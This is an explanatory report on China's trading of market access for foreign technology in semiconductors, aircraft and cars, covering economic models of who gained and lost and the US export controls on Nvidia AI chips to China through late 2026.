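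Officials at China's science ministry reviewed the project in 2002 and concluded that it had achieved none of its aims, which were Chinese-owned technology, an internationally competitive company and a large group of trained specialists. They still thought it better than going alone, estimating that China would then have needed 15 years to do what the venture had done in five. They did not explain that estimate, and some customers doubted the plant's claimed capabilities.

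US export controls influenced the choice of partner, but the memory slump and NEC's decline did more to end the arrangement. The plant stopped making memory chips in 2003 and became a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Hua Hong NEC (2007) announced that it would license a 0.13-micron process from Cypress, an American firm, for chips that keep their data when the power is off. By then the largest chipmakers were working at half that size or less. But Hua Hong survived, and Caixin's *Chip Foundries Kick Off State-Backed Consolidation Drive* (2025) names it as one of China's two biggest foundries.

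### What the failed ventures left behind

Huajing's fab recovered once its management changed. In 1998 a Hong Kong company, CSMC, leased it, brought in managers and engineers from Taiwan and the United States, and made it profitable within a year, according to Li and Lazonick. Many of the fab's engineers had sat idle under Huajing. The turnaround encouraged the government to recruit ethnic Chinese engineers from abroad, and in 2000 it extended its incentives to chip firms regardless of ownership.

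That year Richard Chang, who had spent 20 years at Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in Shanghai as a wholly foreign-owned foundry. He brought several hundred ethnic Chinese engineers and managers from abroad, and SMIC built them apartments and a school. The company was in production within two years and, in VerWey's account, stayed only a year or two behind the industry's leaders. SMIC also used foreign technology, and Semiconductor Digest's *China update* reports that its process came from Toshiba. But unlike Hua Hong, it had engineers who had run such processes before.

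It is unclear how much the earlier ventures helped SMIC. Li and Lazonick say the NEC project led Shanghai to invest in infrastructure and skilled labour for the industry. A few Taiwanese managers also came to China through CSMC and moved on to other chipmakers. But SMIC preferred to hire new graduates because it did not want the habits of engineers from state-owned fabs. The ventures therefore probably helped SMIC less than Shanghai Bell's engineers helped Huawei.

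SMIC also lost its early position. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, sued it over intellectual property, and Chang had to leave in 2009. SMIC cut its investment to stay profitable, and by 2014 it was almost four generations behind. It reached 14-nanometre chips (0.014 microns) only after it and its subsidiaries had received 21 billion yuan between 2015 and 2018, much of it from a state fund.

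### AMD and Hygon

In 2016 AMD, an American processor company, made a different kind of bargain, licensing a processor design. Its chips use x86, the set of basic instructions that most PC and server software is written for. Only Intel and AMD sold x86 processors on a large scale, so a licence was worth a lot to a newcomer. According to *China Calling* (Smith, 2016), AMD supplied the designs and engineering help, while an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences supplied the money and the remaining technical staff. AMD was to receive $293 million, plus royalties.

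AMD also had an x86 agreement with Intel that it could not breach. According to TechPowerUp, AMD solved this by using two companies. It owned 51% of the one that held the licence and 30% of the other, Hygon, which designed the chips. Hygon's first processor appeared in 2018 and was reportedly almost identical to AMD's own server chip apart from its identification numbers (Feldman, 2018, *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs*). Hygon could sell it only in China, the same kind of territorial limit that Kawasaki had relied on.

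AMD licensed only the first generation of its Zen processors and withheld later designs, as its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. A few weeks later, on 24 June, the US government put Hygon and its affiliates on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need an export licence to receive American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) cited Hygon's links with Sugon, a supercomputer maker that had publicly acknowledged military customers, and stated that export licence applications would be denied by default.

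AMD then stopped giving technical help. Hygon kept the licence and developed its later products itself, according to its Shanghai listing notice (Hygon, 2022). It had three generations of processors by the end of 2023, according to a research note for investors (2024). Its revenue rose from 2.3 billion yuan in 2021 to 14.4 billion in 2025, according to its 2025 environmental, social and governance report (Hygon, 2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure of Hygon's technology, because Chinese policy encourages banks and telephone companies to replace foreign processors.

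This is still a better result than Hua Hong's. Hygon's engineers could adapt a modern design after the foreign partner had left, which is the second step of domestic capability. It is harder to show that Hygon reached the third step, because its later chips build on the licensed one, and it told investors that it might lose the use of AMD's technology or have too little of its own. Hygon's engineers already had the design when the export control took effect, but the control cut them off from the people who had made it.

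The difference probably lies in what the two foreign firms sold. A processor design is a set of files that engineers can study, test and change, whereas much of a manufacturing process is tacit knowledge. Hygon also depends on other firms to manufacture its chips, so it did not have to solve the manufacturing problem that Hua Hong could not.

### McDonnell Douglas in Shanghai

McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft maker that later merged with Boeing, agreed in 1985 to let a Shanghai factory assemble its MD-82 airliner from kits. The factory had already built a Chinese airliner, the Y-10, which first flew in 1980 and which the government abandoned in the mid-1980s. By the mid-1990s Shanghai had assembled 35 of the American jets. The work was good enough for the US aviation regulator to extend McDonnell Douglas's production certificate to the factory.

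A second, more ambitious agreement covered the newer MD-90, with factories in four Chinese cities making most of the airframe. The partners first planned 40 aircraft and then cut the number to be built in China to 20. Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and decided to end MD-90 production. The Chinese factories completed only two aircraft.

The Shanghai factory had learned to build an airliner from McDonnell Douglas's drawings, but it had not received the design data or the right to continue without the company, and the engines came from abroad. When McDonnell Douglas lost interest, the factory had no product. US export controls played a small part. In 1994 McDonnell Douglas sold China used machine tools for the programme, and some went to a factory in Nanchang that made military equipment. The company settled the resulting case in 2001 for $2.1 million.

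Some of the skills and equipment survived. Chinese engineers reused the MD-90's tooling and fuselage shape for a regional jet, the ARJ21, and the Shanghai factory became part of COMAC, the state-owned aircraft maker that China founded in 2008. The ARJ21 took 14 years from its launch in 2002 to its first passengers, a long time for an aircraft based partly on an existing one. Much of that time went on testing and certification, which the Shanghai factory had never had to handle while it was assembling kits.

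### The C919 and its suppliers

COMAC's main product, the C919, competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It first flew in 2017, and China's regulator certified it in 2022. COMAC designed the airframe and assembles the aircraft, but it relies on foreign firms for most of the complex systems. Officials wanted these suppliers to work through joint ventures in China. General Electric and the state aerospace group AVIC formed an equally owned company to make the avionics, the electronics behind the cockpit displays and navigation. Other suppliers, including Honeywell, Parker and Liebherr, set up ventures for systems such as brakes, hydraulics and landing gear.

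These ventures trade market access for technology with parts suppliers rather than with an aircraft manufacturer. They can teach Chinese staff to produce and maintain a system, but the foreign partner still designs the next one and must consider its other customers, Boeing and Airbus. A part counted as made in China may therefore be a foreign design built in a partly foreign-owned factory.

The engines are still imported from CFM, which is owned by General Electric and the French company Safran. In May 2025 the United States suspended licences to export engine technology to COMAC, then restored them in July after trade talks. China has been developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A, but had not certified it by the start of 2026. The flight controls, avionics and auxiliary power unit also depend on foreign firms.

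COMAC planned to deliver 75 C919s in 2025, lowered the target to 25 and missed that too. It entered 2026 making fewer than two a month, while Airbus and Boeing each deliver hundreds of comparable jets a year. The C919 also lacks the European certificate it would need to reach most foreign markets, and in 2025 the head of the European regulator said approval could take another three to six years.

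### Why the know-how is hard to transfer

Much of chipmaking is finding out why chips fail. A wafer's yield is the share of its chips that work, and Rhodium Group's *All In* illustrates why yield matters. If a wafer has 20 random defects and each ruins one chip, a wafer of 600 small phone processors will have 580 that work, or 97%, while a wafer of 66 large AI processors will have only 46, or 70%. Halving the defects would raise the phone processors' yield by less than two percentage points and the AI processors' yield by 15. So a fab that cannot trace its defects may still make small chips profitably, but its large processors will be very expensive.

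Tracing defects takes experience with a particular set of machines. Staff at Shanghai Belling, the chip venture connected with Shanghai Bell, reportedly guessed at their yield. Chinese universities could not quickly provide that experience either, because their students had no chance to work with advanced tools, according to Semiconductor Digest.

No single partner owns all of the technology, either. NEC could run a fab, but other companies built many of the machines inside it. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints the circuits, and a handful of Western firms make large jet engines. The railway ministry could replace Siemens with Alstom, whereas a buyer of the most advanced lithography machines can get them only from ASML. Having so few suppliers makes export controls more effective. In October 2023 the United States extended its rules to certain foreign-made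 lithography machines even if they had no American content, with an exemption for countries that had equivalent controls.

Certification makes airliners harder still. A manufacturer has to understand its design well enough to give a regulator evidence of how the aircraft behaves when an engine fails or ice forms on the wing. Chinese train makers could work out the reasons behind the foreign designs while their trains were already running on a network whose owner wanted them to succeed, but an aircraft maker has to do most of this work before it can carry passengers.

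Chip technology kept advancing during Huajing's eight-year delay, which would have mattered much less in an industry where products last for decades. Airliners do last that long, but there the danger was that the foreign partner would drop the product. The foreign firms that signed also tended to be under pressure. NEC's chip business had passed its peak, McDonnell Douglas was losing ground to Boeing and Airbus, and AMD had just made a large loss. A struggling firm has less to lose from a future rival and needs the money more, but it may also have less to teach or may not survive to complete the project.

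Technology transfer through partnerships can work in semiconductors. In the late 1980s Philips entered joint ventures in both Taiwan and Shanghai. The Taiwanese one was TSMC, which was free to make chips for any customer and drew on engineers whom Taiwan's public research institute had been training since the 1970s. The Shanghai plant still sold about 85% of its output to Philips in 1995 and never found much other business. Because Philips was a partner in both, their different results probably owe more to the engineers and the freedom each venture had than to any reluctance by Philips to share technology.

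## Who gained and who lost across the economy

Studies of cars, trains and chips can show what local firms learned, but not whether the country as a whole gained or what the foreign firms' home countries lost. Economists have addressed these questions by comparing thousands of firms across Chinese manufacturing and by modeling the world economy with and without the policy. The comparisons are stronger evidence, but only the models produce figures for whole countries, and those figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

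### A tax paid in know-how

A firm that has designed a car can use the design in Germany and Brazil at the same time. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2013; journal version 2015) call such know-how technology capital, and they include brands and ways of running a company as well as research. Firms that own a lot of it have good reason to use it in every large market, so investment from the United States, Western Europe and Japan should have flowed heavily into China as it grew. Instead, their share of foreign investment in China fell from roughly 70% in 1990 to less than 30% in 2010.

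The three economists blame the market-access bargain. In their model, a multinational decides how much of its know-how to use in China, and every year it must hand part of that to a Chinese firm, which can then use it anywhere in China. The more the multinational brings in, the larger the share it must hand over, so a cautious firm keeps its best ideas at home. The know-how that it still has to itself in China changes each year like this:

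next year's know-how = this year's × (1 − 8% that goes out of date) × (1 − share handed over) + new investment

At 4.5% a year, a firm would hand over 37% of its original know-how within ten years, even if none of it went out of date.

Nobody can observe that share, so the economists chose the values that made the model reproduce the falling share of investment from rich countries. This gave 0.2% a year in 1990 and 4.5% in 2010. They compared these values with patents in the car industry. Chinese carmakers with foreign partners owned or shared 1,078 Chinese patents, against 14,500 for the foreign partners, which implies that the foreign firms handed over about 1% a year. If every patent of the independent Chinese carmakers also counts as foreign know-how, the figure rises to 5.1%. The 2010 value is therefore close to an extreme case in which independent carmakers such as Geely and BYD invented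 nothing of their own, which is hard to believe given their later success. However, the patent counts leave out licences for existing patents, which would raise the estimates.

The patent records better support another part of the model, in which the Chinese partner has rights to the technology only within China. Between 2005 and 2010, large multinationals shared 10,184 Chinese patent applications with Chinese partners, and only 21 of these had a matching foreign application that named the Chinese firm. Firms that cannot use their know-how abroad should invest little there, and by 2010 China's cumulative investment abroad was only about 40% of the foreign investment it had received. The model predicts 50% with the policy and more than 200% without it.

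In the model, demanding technology in exchange for market access was worth 4.5% of consumption to China every year, compared with a world in which it had made no such demands after 1990. The United States, Western Europe and Japan each lost about 0.5%. Brazil, Russia and India, which the model treats as one economy, lost a larger share than any of those three, because they made similar demands of foreign firms and China's policy left less technology for them to demand. According to Prescott, the policy led rich countries' firms to invest less in new ideas, and by 2010 their stock of know-how was about 5% smaller than it would have been otherwise.

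Much of China's gain in this model comes from a change in who owns the know-how. Chinese factories would make money from foreign designs either way, but under the bargain Chinese firms keep more of the profit. The model's forecast for ending the policy after 2010 fits this reading. Chinese firms would do far more research and hold 18.5% of the world's know-how by 2030 instead of 10.5%, yet Chinese income per person would stay at about 20% of the American level. A country can therefore gain from the bargain even if its engineers learn little.

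The model's weak point is that it infers demands for technology from investment, so it counts anything else that held back rich countries' firms as such a demand. Holmes and colleagues rule out distance and language, which did not change over the period. But *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports that joint ventures fell from 63% of foreign investment in 1997 to just over a fifth in 2012, which is odd if demands for technology were growing as fast as the model implies. Surveys offer the model some support. In one that Holmes and colleagues cite, 57% of the American firms in China that gave an opinion said the demands were increasing.

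### What partners and other Chinese firms gained

Jiang and colleagues found that foreign firms preferred Chinese partners that were larger, more productive, more inventive and already improving faster than other firms. Strengths that these partners already had would therefore look like effects of the ventures in a simple comparison of firms with and without foreign partners.

One study followed Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 and compared how firms changed after entering joint ventures with how other firms changed over the same years. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and machinery, rose by 7.3% more among the joint venture partners, and patent applications rose by about 6% more. The two groups had moved in parallel before the ventures began. The estimated productivity gain is 15% under a method that better accounts for ventures starting in different years.

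Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, matched each of 176 Chinese firms that formed a first joint venture with up to four firms in the same industry that resembled it in size, exports and patents but never formed one. Four years later, the partners' sales were 27% higher relative to the matched firms. Sales can rise for reasons other than learning, such as orders from the venture itself, but the partners' patents had also shifted towards the fields in which their foreign partner was strong, which suggests that they did learn from it. However, matching can't account for differences that researchers don't observe, and a foreign firm may have picked a partner for one of these, such as its promising managers.

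Some partners learned much more than others. In Jiang and colleagues' data, small, young and private firms gained the most. Gains were close to zero for old firms, and the estimate for fully state-owned firms was negative. Partners of American firms gained about 13% in productivity, with a wide margin of error, and partners of British firms gained more.

Knowledge also reached firms outside the ventures. Before China joined the WTO in 2001, each extra percentage point of an industry's sales that came from joint ventures was associated with about 0.9% higher productivity at other firms in the industry. Afterwards this rose to about 1.5%, and firms that sold to joint ventures began to benefit as well, even though China dropped the joint-venture requirement in many industries at the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign firms shared more once WTO rules gave them some protection. If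 they are right, requiring joint ventures was not what made them useful. But the estimate compares the whole economy before and after 2001, and much else changed in those years, including access to export markets.

Choi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction over a longer period, from 1999 to 2012. Chinese firms grew faster, exported more and patented more in industries where foreign-owned production had expanded most.

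Ma and Zhang (2025), in *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?*, use patent data and a model to estimate the total of these effects. Without multinationals' production in China and the spillovers from it, they estimate, the stock of ideas that China owns would be 30% smaller. A 2023 version put the figure at 36%, according to ITIF, and also estimated that without the technology demands alone, China's technology stock would be 27% smaller but its GDP only 2.9% lower. The gap probably reflects ownership again, since foreign firms would still have used much of the technology in China.

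A market-access bargain taxes foreign firms, but in Ma and Zhang's (2024) model, China could raise its real income by up to 8% by subsidising them. In Holmes and colleagues' model, by contrast, China lost slightly from opening further to foreign investment, because foreign firms could then earn as much while handing over less technology. Spillovers are weak in their model, and removing them hardly changes the results. The comparisons of firms suggest that spillovers are larger, which strengthens the case for attracting foreign firms rather than taxing them.

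### Losses that the signing firm ignores

A foreign firm deciding whether to trade technology for market access has no reason to count the harm a new rival will do to other firms in its own country, which economists call an externality. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) quotes a remark about American companies that enter China: "They don't care if all their US competitors lose."

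The hypothetical firm signed for $2 billion in profit because its own expected loss was only $0.6 billion. Signing raised the chance of a strong Chinese rival from 40% to 50%. If that rival would also cost other American firms $20 billion, their expected loss from the deal is $2 billion. The signing firm is $1.4 billion better off, but American firms as a group, including the signer, are $0.6 billion worse off.

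Choi and colleagues looked for such losses among 1,017 listed American manufacturers between 1999 and 2012. They measured how much foreign-owned production in China had grown in each industry, relative to the industry's sales there in 1998. Each extra percentage point of this growth was associated with 0.11 percentage points less sales growth for an American firm in the same industry. Employment, investment and research spending also grew more slowly, but there was no clear effect on patents. The pattern held when they left out the American firms that had invested in China, so companies moving their own factories there cannot fully explain it.

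It is harder to show that the investment in China caused the losses, because industries that are easy to move to low-wage countries would attract investment in China and shrink in the United States anyway. The study therefore predicted investment in China from what Korean and Japanese firms were doing in India, which should not depend on anything particular to the United States and China. The estimated harm came out larger, at about 0.17 points. This does not fully solve the problem, because Korean and Japanese firms would also have moved the easily moved industries to India. The study's own checks found that those industries employed more production workers, but allowing for this barely changed the result, which is reassuring.

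The measure also counts factories owned by firms from any country, with or without a Chinese partner. It is therefore stronger evidence that foreign investment in China hurt American firms than that technology demands hurt them.

### A ban in 1999 and a ban in 2025

To estimate the effect on whole countries, Choi and colleagues built a model in which each industry has a leading American firm, a leading Chinese firm and smaller firms in both countries. The two leaders can form a joint venture and share its profits. While it lasts, the Chinese leader has about a 15% chance each year of catching up completely with its partner, compared with 2.4% without a venture. The average wait would be about six and a half years instead of 42. The researchers then changed the history and measured the effect on welfare, expressed as an equivalent permanent change in consumption:

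| Change to what happened | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No new ventures from 1999 | +1.2% | −10.3% |
| No new ventures from 1999 where the American leader is at least about twice as productive | +1.3% | −10.3% |
| Ventures continue, without the direct technology transfer | +3.2% | −5.3% |
| No new ventures from 2025 | −0.7% | −2.5% |

A 1999 ban would have lowered Americans' consumption for about 20 years, while they went without the ventures' profits and fees, and raised it only after that. Someone who gives the distant future less weight than it has in the model could reasonably reject the ban. Anyone who gives the two countries' welfare equal weight would also reject it, because it lowers their combined welfare unless American welfare counts about eight times as much as Chinese welfare.

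The gains from forgoing the ventures would also have been uneven. The leading American firms would have lost 22% of their profits, while smaller firms' profits would have risen by 4.9% and workers' income by 2.9%. Relative to national income, the leaders would have lost about 1.0 percentage point, while smaller firms would have gained 0.3 points and workers 2.6. American firms as a group therefore did better with the ventures. Workers lost the most, as production moved to China and the United States gave up its lead in the industries where that lead was largest. A firm deciding whether to form a venture ignores the effect on wages, just as it ignores the effect on competitors.

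In the model, making the leaders compensate other American firms for their losses was a better policy than a ban. With compensation required, the leaders would have formed fewer ventures and American welfare would have risen by 1.7%. Banning the remaining ventures would then have reduced American welfare by 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that such compensation would be hard to enforce.

By 2025 the average American lead had shrunk so much that a ban would protect little and still cost American firms their profits from the Chinese market. This average does not show whether a ban would be worthwhile in industries where the lead is still large. But restricting only those industries would give the leading firms less reason to extend their lead past the point at which the ban begins.

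One of the three assumptions that matter most in the model is that a Chinese partner can leap to the foreign firm's level however far behind it starts. The average gap at the beginning was nearly tenfold. VoxChina's *The Impact of FDI on Domestic Firm Innovation* notes that firms too far behind cannot absorb what foreign investors bring, and the state-owned carmakers spent decades with their partners without catching up in petrol engines. Cutting the extra yearly chance of such a leap from 13 to 8 percentage points in the model lowers the American gain from a 1999 ban to 0.9%, down from 1.2%.

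The model's results also depend on how research responds. In the model, American leaders do less research once ventures spread, because a lead is worth less when the technology leaks. With research held fixed, the American gain falls to 0.4%. Chinese leaders also do less research, because they can borrow technology instead of inventing it. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from firms, since Chinese partners patented more after forming a venture, as the train makers did after 2004.

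Finally, the United States is the only foreign source of technology in the model, and China does not respond to a ban. China could have turned to German, British or Japanese firms, as the railway ministry turned to Alstom when Siemens asked too much, and it could have spent more on its own research. The researchers reply that an American ban might also have made firms elsewhere less anxious to sign before a competitor did. That is possible, but the rail tenders suggest that China would usually have found another willing seller, so the loss of 10.3% is probably too high.

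### Why the car estimate is so much smaller

The headline figures differ partly because the models measure different things. Estimates of how much worse off China would be if foreign firms had come without having to hand over technology are fairly close: 4.5% of consumption in Holmes and colleagues, 5.3% in Choi and colleagues, and 2.9% of GDP in the 2023 version of Ma and Zhang's paper. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Ma and Zhang built on the framework of Holmes and colleagues.

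The estimates for the United States are further apart, with losses of about 0.5% and 3.2%. The lower figure comes from Holmes and colleagues, who assume that Chinese firms cannot use the transferred technology outside China, so foreign firms lose only there. In the other model, Chinese firms use it to compete everywhere. Kawasaki's experience suggests that some technology does cross the border, but 3.2% is probably too high, since that model assumes China learns only from American firms.

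Even a gain of 3% to 5% for the whole of China can be consistent with the evidence from the car industry, where joint ownership accounted for only about 8.3% of the partners' improvement in quality. The car figure covers only the partners' own cars and leaves out benefits that reached the whole industry, which the wider studies find were large. SAIC, for example, could earn half the profit on a General Motors model, and so add to China's income, without its own models getting any better.

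The carmakers were also unusual recipients of foreign technology. Most were old and state-owned, and Jiang and colleagues found little or no gain for either kind of firm. A small private manufacturer with an American partner probably learned much more.

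## AI chips for China: access to compute without the means to make it

A Chinese carmaker that shared a factory with Volkswagen could at least watch German engineers at work, whereas a company that buys an AI chip gets a finished product. The chip supplies compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and its owner can use it without knowing how to make it.

Taking an AI chip apart does not help much either. Huawei learned from dismantling an imported telephone switch, but the hard part of an AI chip is manufacturing it. A modern one combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips, but TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan and a few other firms supply the memory. Nvidia therefore could not teach a customer the whole process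 even if it were willing.

Chinese companies can also rent compute remotely from data centres abroad, or learn to make chips themselves. If the supplier stops, a buyer keeps its old chips but gets no replacements, and a renter loses access when the contract ends. Only a producer can carry on, and production depends on tacit know-how and foreign machines that the earlier chip ventures never secured. Buyers and renters do learn how to run thousands of chips together, but much of that experience is with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which makes it harder to switch to Chinese chips later.

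### US rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports to China of its most powerful AI chips and the machines to make them. Within months Nvidia had released the A800 and H800, cut-down chips that stayed under the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, closed this gap a year later with a new rating, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A data-centre chip rated 4,800 or more needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. Rhodium Group explains that BIS also covered chips rated as low as 1,600 if they packed enough processing power into a small area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips.

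Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the H20 and urged local companies not to buy it.

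The H200's rating is more than six times the H20's. In 2025, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The US government began considering applications case by case in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the terms. The chips had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charged a 25% import tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

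Few chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. But he told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which did not allow the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent until August.

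In November the US government turned to rented compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and investigators suspected it of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS, which is part of Commerce, stated when it issued the new rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026).

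According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November suppliers anywhere in the world have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP across one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration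 had never enforced.

Renting had been the easiest legal way to use the best chips. As recently as April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, described it as generally permitted. The new rule includes claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable, so some data-centre owners may end up in court.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s and similar licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the disputes they left open. Chinese companies therefore began December 2026 with no new H200s on the way, a deadline on much of their rented compute,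 and no legal way to buy Nvidia's newer chips.

### Both governments set conditions

In the car and rail bargains, the Chinese government set the conditions and foreign firms decided whether to accept them. For the H200, the US government decided who could buy and took a quarter of the value, and Beijing then limited how many chips could enter the country. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, Reuters reported, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

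That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which amounts to only 120,000 chips even at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales or the report overstated how many were there.

Even half that stock would be a lot of compute to leave in a warehouse. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The Chinese government made a similar choice when it favoured local telephone switches in the 1990s. It may also have been holding out for newer chips, or assuming that its companies could use their H200s abroad, in which case it gave up less than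 it seems.

The acceptance formula from the first section, which weighs the profit from a deal against the extra danger of a local rival, helps explain why Nvidia and Beijing disagree. Sharing a car design added to that danger, but a customer learns nothing about making chips from buying them, and each sale takes an order away from Huawei. The extra danger is therefore probably slightly below zero, so Nvidia gains from selling even before counting the profit. Huang lobbied for months to be allowed to sell, while Beijing had the opposite interest because it wants a local rival.

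The formula leaves out losses to other American companies, as it did for cars. The firms most exposed this time are American AI developers, who buy from Nvidia and compete with its Chinese customers. The US government also worries about the Chinese military using the chips.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Huawei now designs China's leading AI chips, under the name Ascend, and the foundry SMIC is taking over their manufacture. Epoch AI compared them with Nvidia's, converting each company's output into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022:

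| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Rough price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| All AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power, so Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's upper estimate is 6%. The comparison uses specifications on paper, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real gap is probably wider.

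Huawei is more competitive on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model. The two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar if Epoch AI's guess at Huawei's price is right. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* similarly finds that Nvidia's lead is largest in training, where one chip from its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, is worth about five of Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

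Memory limits Huawei's output most. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 use slower, more available memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 240,000 or so use Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM once the stockpile runs out, its compute could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise that to only about 11%.

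SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Without the latest lithography machines, SMIC will probably not print anything denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade. Huawei has cut the size of its logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve its yield. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

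Huawei still can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. It expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, reports a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei will have about half of China's AI chip market in 2026, while Nvidia's share falls to 8% from 39% in 2024. Because that market is short of chips, Huawei's share of it is a poor measure of how much compute China has.

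Estimates of China's AI compute depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later *AI chips* uses customs and production records to estimate that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes compute rented abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

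Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

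### Why one purchase does not last

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory, so by speed the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to 600,000 H100s. That is about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output and about ten days of Nvidia's. How much they matter depends on what everyone else is buying.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means that it doubles about every nine months. If a purchase equals a share S of the world's quarterly sales today, then t months later the same chips equal

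S × 2^(−t/9)

If quarterly sales double every nine months, a purchase equal to 8% of one quarter's sales would equal 4% of a quarter's sales nine months later, 1% after 27 months and 0.5% after three years. Total compute in use grows at about the same pace, so roughly half of it is always less than nine months old. A buyer that owned a tenth of the world's compute and then stopped buying would own about a twentieth nine months later.

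The chips do not slow down, and a hospital or a bank could use the same H200s for years. The loss matters to an AI developer whose competitors' compute keeps growing. That growth comes partly from higher spending, so an old chip falls behind a new one more slowly than the formula suggests. The pace may also ease, since sales grew about sixfold in 2023.

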